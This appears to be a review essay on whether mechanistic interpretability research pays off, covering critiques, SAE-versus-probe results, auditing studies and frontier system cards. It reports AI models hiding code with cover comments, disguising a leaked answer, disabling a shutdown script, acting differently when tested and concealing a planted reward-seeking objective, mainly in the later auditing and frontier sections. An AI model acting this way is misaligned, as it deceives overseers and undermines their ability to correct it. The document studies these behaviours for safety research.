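Ngo has a good reply to the demand that interpretability researchers name the payoff in advance, but little reply on how many people should do the work, where he had partly conceded the point. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford reply to skeptics, addresses the related view that engineers need results more than understanding. It grants that waiting to see may be reasonable, but points out that anyone who waits should hope someone else is doing the analysis.

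Rohin Shah defended interpretability on more practical grounds. He sees his company's work on it as a bet on new *affordances*, things people will be able to do with a model that they can't do now. If a tool could show what a model was thinking about, two AIs debating before a human judge could criticize each other's hidden reasoning as well as each other's stated arguments. If a model did something alarming, investigators could check whether it was deceiving people or just didn't know some fact.

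Shah doesn't plan each project backward from such uses, because he thinks it is too hard to predict which tools will exist. But he likes projects with a practical task, such as fixing a fault in a model, since researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at it. Some of his colleagues worried that this would draw effort away from basic problems like superposition. A later essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, takes up that worry. It argues that if reviewers compare every interpretability result with a black-box method that takes fewer resources, the research that survives will be whatever wins the comparison, which may not be what taught people the most.

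Shah's second reply was that much of the post would count against *any* attempt to build aligned models. Other alignment techniques can also help companies make more capable AI, and models can learn to fool those techniques too. If Segerie wanted a very long pause in AI progress, Shah wrote, he should have attacked theories of impact for alignment in general. Segerie largely accepted this. He said that he thought most alignment work was less important than governance, that a pause was his secondary goal, and that he had picked interpretability partly as a narrow target to practice his writing on.

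### Could the research do harm?

The first harm Segerie worries about is false confidence. He recalls spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and feeling afterward that he understood far more than he did. He also thinks people judge interpretability too kindly. In 2023, researchers found pieces of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safety training, without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspects that the AI safety community would have been much more excited if interpretability researchers had found them. He also worries about *safety washing*, in which safety research mainly serves to make a company's other work look responsible.

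Segerie's second worry is that interpretability will make AI more capable. He says understanding induction heads had already helped people design better architectures. The logit lens is a technique that reads off a model's provisional guess at the next word partway through the calculation. People were using a very similar technique to make models run faster, not to check them for deception. Segerie expects this pattern to continue, because speed and accuracy are easy to measure and safety isn't. He concludes that once interpretability becomes useful, it will be too dangerous to publish.

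Segerie complained that interpretability supports the idea that companies must build dangerous AI and then align it. Ngo replied that he was strongly against arguments that people shouldn't do useful work because it will encourage others to do bad things. That is a reasonable answer to Segerie's complaint, but it doesn't apply to false confidence, where the problem is that the work isn't useful enough.

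Segerie later withdrew most of the second worry because interpretability hadn't made models much more capable and seemed easier to use for removing abilities than for adding them. He still wouldn't be very surprised if it led to a new kind of AI that learned from much less data.

### Where else could the people go?

At ARENA, a course that trains people for technical work in AI safety, 14 of 16 projects were on interpretability. Segerie cites other signs of the field's popularity, including that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. He thinks interpretability attracts people because it is fun and suits anyone with a background in mathematics or machine learning, and he admits that he has steered too many people toward it.

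The organizer of that round of ARENA disagreed strongly, saying that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to decide what anyone would work on afterward. The organizer also said that some participants' views of interpretability had improved during the course and others' had worsened, while their views of technical safety research as a whole had mostly improved. The organizer had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research.

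This objection is important because the loss to safety when someone works on interpretability depends on what they would have done instead. If they would have left the field, the loss is close to zero. One course and one career can't show how common that is. The organizer also agreed that the course may have leaned too far toward interpretability.

The same argument is harder to make about senior researchers, who could clearly do other things. Segerie told Shah that Google DeepMind should use its prestige to publish work that helps with governance, and leave interpretability to people outside the big companies because interpretability doesn't need much computing power. He later weakened that last point by noting that SAEs need so much computing power that Anthropic hadn't applied them to its largest model.

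Segerie's priorities were tests for dangerous capabilities, public demonstrations of what can go wrong, technical work that regulators need, and outreach. He pointed out that people understand nuclear weapons completely and are still in danger from them. He thought that enough coordination between companies and governments would guarantee humanity's survival, and that no amount of interpretability could. Ngo replied that Segerie had mostly asserted the value of these alternatives, and that research on coordination tends to be shallow. Segerie agreed that he hadn't made the positive case and hoped to do so in another post. His argument is incomplete without it, because claiming that other work would do more good than interpretability requires evidence about both.

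In his self-review, Segerie went back over his claims and gave each a rough probability of having been right:

| Claim from 2023 | Segerie's later estimate |
|---|---|
| Interpretability doesn't predict future systems well | over 90% |
| The field should have a wider mix of projects | over 90% |
| Interpretability gives a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Whatever people want from it, they can probably do better without it | 30–70% |
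| Auditing for deception with it is out of reach | 30–70% |
| It could do harm by making AI more capable | 10–30% |
| Once it is useful, it will be too dangerous to publish | under 10% |

He had come to think interpretability was more feasible than he had claimed, mainly because of SAEs and methods for steering a model through its activations. He also wrote that he should have been more charitable about the value of simply understanding models. But he hadn't changed his mind about priorities. He thought companies' published safety policies had done much more to reduce risk than interpretability research at DeepMind and OpenAI, and he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

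## Have interpretability tools done better than simpler methods?

Casper had been asking for such a technique since 2023. By his test, an interpretability tool counts as useful when engineers can do a practical task better with it than with other methods. In 2024 he sorted safety-oriented interpretability research into five tiers:

| Tier | What the researchers have done | Casper's view in 2024 |
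|---|---|---|
| 1. Pontification | Offered an interpretation and treated it as established | Common |
| 2. Basic science | Used an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, that came true | Real science, but not necessarily useful |
| 3. Streetlight or toy demonstration | Done a useful kind of task on a toy problem or hand-picked examples | Some solid recent work |
| 4. Useful engineering | Done a practical task better than other techniques can | Barely reached |
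| 5. Net safety benefit | Shown that a useful tool also reduces risk more than it helps build stronger AI | Not reached |

One tier 3 result was Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified a single SAE feature. Casper's tier 4 example was a 2023 study of AlphaZero, a chess program. Researchers extracted concepts from its internals and taught them to skilled players, who learned something new about chess. The researchers were looking for individual concepts, so even this success didn't require a full account of how the program plays.

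### Ten predictions and two markets

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which came out later that month. He gave 80 to 99% to three modest ones, such as people looking at what activates a feature and judging whether it makes sense. The other seven got between 5 and 25%. They included finding and fixing a harmful behavior (25%) and using an SAE to detect unusual inputs (15%). The paper did the three modest things and none of the others. Casper's scoring rule reduces to a subtraction:

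score = number achieved − sum of the probabilities = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, but the score is very weak evidence of that. His probabilities for the seven harder items add up to 1.00, so he expected one success on average and saw none. If the items were independent, his probabilities implied about a one in three chance of seeing none. Every prediction also came out the way he thought more likely, so no other combination of results was more probable. His better complaint, which doesn't depend on the score, is that Anthropic had edited the model's behavior using features it had picked itself and hadn't compared this with any other way of editing a model.

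Casper also began to suspect safety washing, because Anthropic kept publishing and heavily promoting hand-picked examples, and the venture capital firm a16z had told policymakers that recent advances had solved AI's "black box" problem. Commenters replied that Anthropic's researchers had said plainly how much remained to be done, and that a16z was responsible for its own false claim. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still wanted researchers to write in a way that was harder to misuse. Another commenter thought it was important to test whether SAEs worked on large models at all, which independent researchers couldn't do. The missing comparisons are a good reason to doubt that the tools were useful yet, but weak evidence about anyone's motives.

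The Manifold forecasting market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* would resolve "yes" only if researchers achieved eight of the ten by 26 May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved "no". Eight was a strange threshold, because Casper had never expected anything close to that many and had said that two of the ten wouldn't really be interpretability.

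Nanda's prediction market was on a better question, whether anyone would use SAEs or something similar to beat the alternatives on a practical task within a year. The probability stood at 63% when Casper called it surprisingly low. By 2025 there were a few such wins, but Nanda's own team thought most of them were niche or contrived. Some involved simple concepts that an SAE could easily pick up, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern).

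### SAEs against linear probes

Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind accompanied that judgment with their own comparison. They trained classifiers to recognize when a user wanted help with something harmful, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different collections. Many of the harmful prompts contained *jailbreaks*, text meant to trick a model into complying, and the test used jailbreaks that the classifiers hadn't seen. Some harmless prompts were designed to look harmful, such as ones that only asked the model to put a dangerous request into capital letters.

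An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, while the SAE-based probes could use only one feature or a few. The researchers expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe with fewer, more meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, but the linear probe did better. It scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes with several SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but got worse on the new ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. A linear probe trained on the SAEs' reconstruction of the activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts, which shows that the SAEs were losing information.

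Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based probes under four difficult conditions: too few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. In all four, these probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe.

SAEs did help the DeepMind team find a mistake in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team fixed the data before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed. Still, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar mistakes just by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

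Sam Marks objected that the experiment tested a claim about classifiers more than about SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into meaningful features, a classifier limited to a few of them might not work better on new kinds of prompts. This seems right, and the DeepMind researchers had also become unsure whether an ideal SAE should do better. But the objection doesn't help interpretability much, because Marks doesn't count a linear probe used only as a classifier as interpretability. He therefore thought that losing to one should lower people's opinion of the whole field, not just of SAEs. Nanda replied that a series of failures had persuaded him, not this one alone, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

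*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results by recommending SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for, and other methods for acting on known concepts. Nanda's team reached much the same view. Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's value lay in such discoveries. He expected more from cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's thinking but have no data that isolates it. He and his collaborators had removed the influence of gender on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, without any examples that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the biographies turned out to work well too.

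### DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and adopted what it called *pragmatic interpretability*. In this approach, researchers start from a safety problem, choose a task on current models that measures progress toward solving it, and try the simplest methods first, even ones that don't look inside the model. The team said this was no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense.

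The announcement gave several reasons. Near-complete reverse engineering still looked very far off, while partial understanding had already been useful. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reproduce activations more accurately with fewer features, but thought afterward that this had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It had learned that much faster by testing them on practical tasks.

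The team's main example was the pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at noticing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%, revealing misaligned behavior that the ordinary tests had missed. But the researchers didn't have to work out how the model recognizes a test, and SAEs did no better than the simple direction.

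In another of the team's examples, the researchers didn't use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

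Richard Ngo objected, much as he had to Segerie, that choosing projects this way steers people away from important science. He saw the change as part of a wider retreat from trying to solve alignment to making small improvements, though he thought it more principled than much of that work. One reply was that most progress happens through small improvements. Dan Hendrycks, by contrast, thought the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable" and that the community should ask why the old approach had dominated for so long.

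The team accepted part of Ngo's point. It wanted some researchers to keep doing open-ended work, though its members disagreed about how many. It argued only that the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic, because plenty of people already go into basic science out of curiosity. The SAE results support this fairly modest claim, but they don't show that a long-term attempt at reverse engineering would fail.

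### Finding planted flaws

Auditing seems like a task where interpretability should have an advantage, because an auditor wants to know why a model behaves as it does. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective: to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a model that grades answers during training, in imitation of human judges. The researchers invented 52 reward-model errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and described them in fake documents mixed into the training data. They also trained the model to conceal its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

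| Team | Access | Time spent by all members | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 hours | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 31 hours | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | 10 hours | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Over 70 hours | No |

The way the teams worked makes the table weaker evidence for SAEs than it appears. Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, relying on black-box methods and the training data. All three successful teams solved the puzzle by finding the fake documents, which team 4 couldn't search for. The organizers had also planned a single team with SAEs, but split it in two after one researcher in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California had woken up. Team 1's time is therefore the best result from a larger group, so comparing it directly with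 team 3's isn't fair.

That researcher had given the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a search engine that matches texts by meaning, and a fake document came up 20th. The search used a small separate model and did not use the model under audit. When the starting point was instead an example of the odd behavior, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, SAEs could still lead to the documents, while the search usually failed. However, the people who ran this comparison already knew the answer.

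In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human auditors with an AI agent so they could run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained each in four ways, making 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

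| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having it continue a reply the auditor has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

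The best tools were all black-box, but without a helper model they were no better than plain conversation. Much of their advantage therefore came from work to make them easy for the agent to use. White-box tools might improve with similar work, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already put considerable effort into filtering those tools' output.

On the easiest group of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained harder not to confess, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs added little overall. In their best case, they raised the number of attempts in which the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 to 8, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. In another case, an SAE pointed to competitive programming, closely related to the planted habit of cheating on coding tests, but the agent didn't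 follow it up. The honesty intervention made matters worse because models confessed to things they hadn't done, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

Black-box methods do so well partly because many models reveal in their outputs what auditors are looking for. In *Pando* (2026), researchers controlled whether models explained their decisions honestly, misleadingly or not at all. With honest explanations, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. Without them, some white-box methods helped, especially those that estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that black-box audits of models with planted medical biases succeeded more often when the models stated their biases more often. All three white-box tools helped to find a bias about race, but for a bias about age, changing the model's activations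 cut the success rate by 21 percentage points.

These results leave a role for white-box methods, because a deceptively aligned model would not explain itself honestly. But the experiments used planted flaws, which can leave unusually clear traces inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors will help as much with ones that arise naturally.

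### Use on frontier models

In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They used SAEs to find an internal sign of misalignment in a model that had passed behavioral tests. This counts against Segerie's expectation that behavioral tests would find such problems first, though a wider set of tests might have caught this one too. A warning sign is also much less than a reverse-engineered account of the model.

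Developers have also used these methods on their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes investigations that used probes, SAEs and an *activation verbalizer*, a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions.

Some of the investigations concerned cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it hid code in a configuration file. It designed the code to erase itself afterward and left a comment giving an innocent reason for the erasure. But features related to concealment and manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another, a search the model wrote exposed the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer, but widened its stated margin of error so that the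 answer wouldn't look suspicious. No worrying features had been active when it wrote the search, which suggested that it had found the answer by accident.

The model's internals helped investigators judge what it was doing, but the transcripts alone could have alarmed a reader without an SAE. In them, the model called its own workaround "sneaky" and reasoned that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

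Anthropic's evidence about test awareness is more impressive, because the model usually didn't say that it thought it was being tested. In audits that contained no obvious mention of testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this belief, compared with roughly 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because they depend heavily on the verbalizer, and a probe for the same thing was noisy and agreed with it only weakly.

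Interventions were harder to interpret. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in an earlier version of the model, it became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but its tendencies to deceive and seek power changed little. In another experiment, researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for passwords and other credentials it shouldn't use. This made the model more likely to recognize the task as unsafe and refuse. In other settings, a moderate increase made bad behavior more common and a larger one triggered refusals. The researchers suspected that the feature represented both the forbidden act and the sense that it was wrong. A developer who assumed that strengthening the feature always increases bad behavior could therefore easily adjust it in the wrong direction.

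Anthropic also tried to explain why some kinds of misbehavior became more common during the later stages of training. The researchers couldn't trace the change to particular internal representations, partly because the effects of individual features shifted during training. In some cases they found an explanation by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behavior.

Anthropic has continued to use white-box monitoring. For Claude Opus 4.7, it sampled conversations during training, picked out those with unusually strong activity in features for concerns such as deception, and had people review them. But observed behavior still strongly influences the company's conclusions. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents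 in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.
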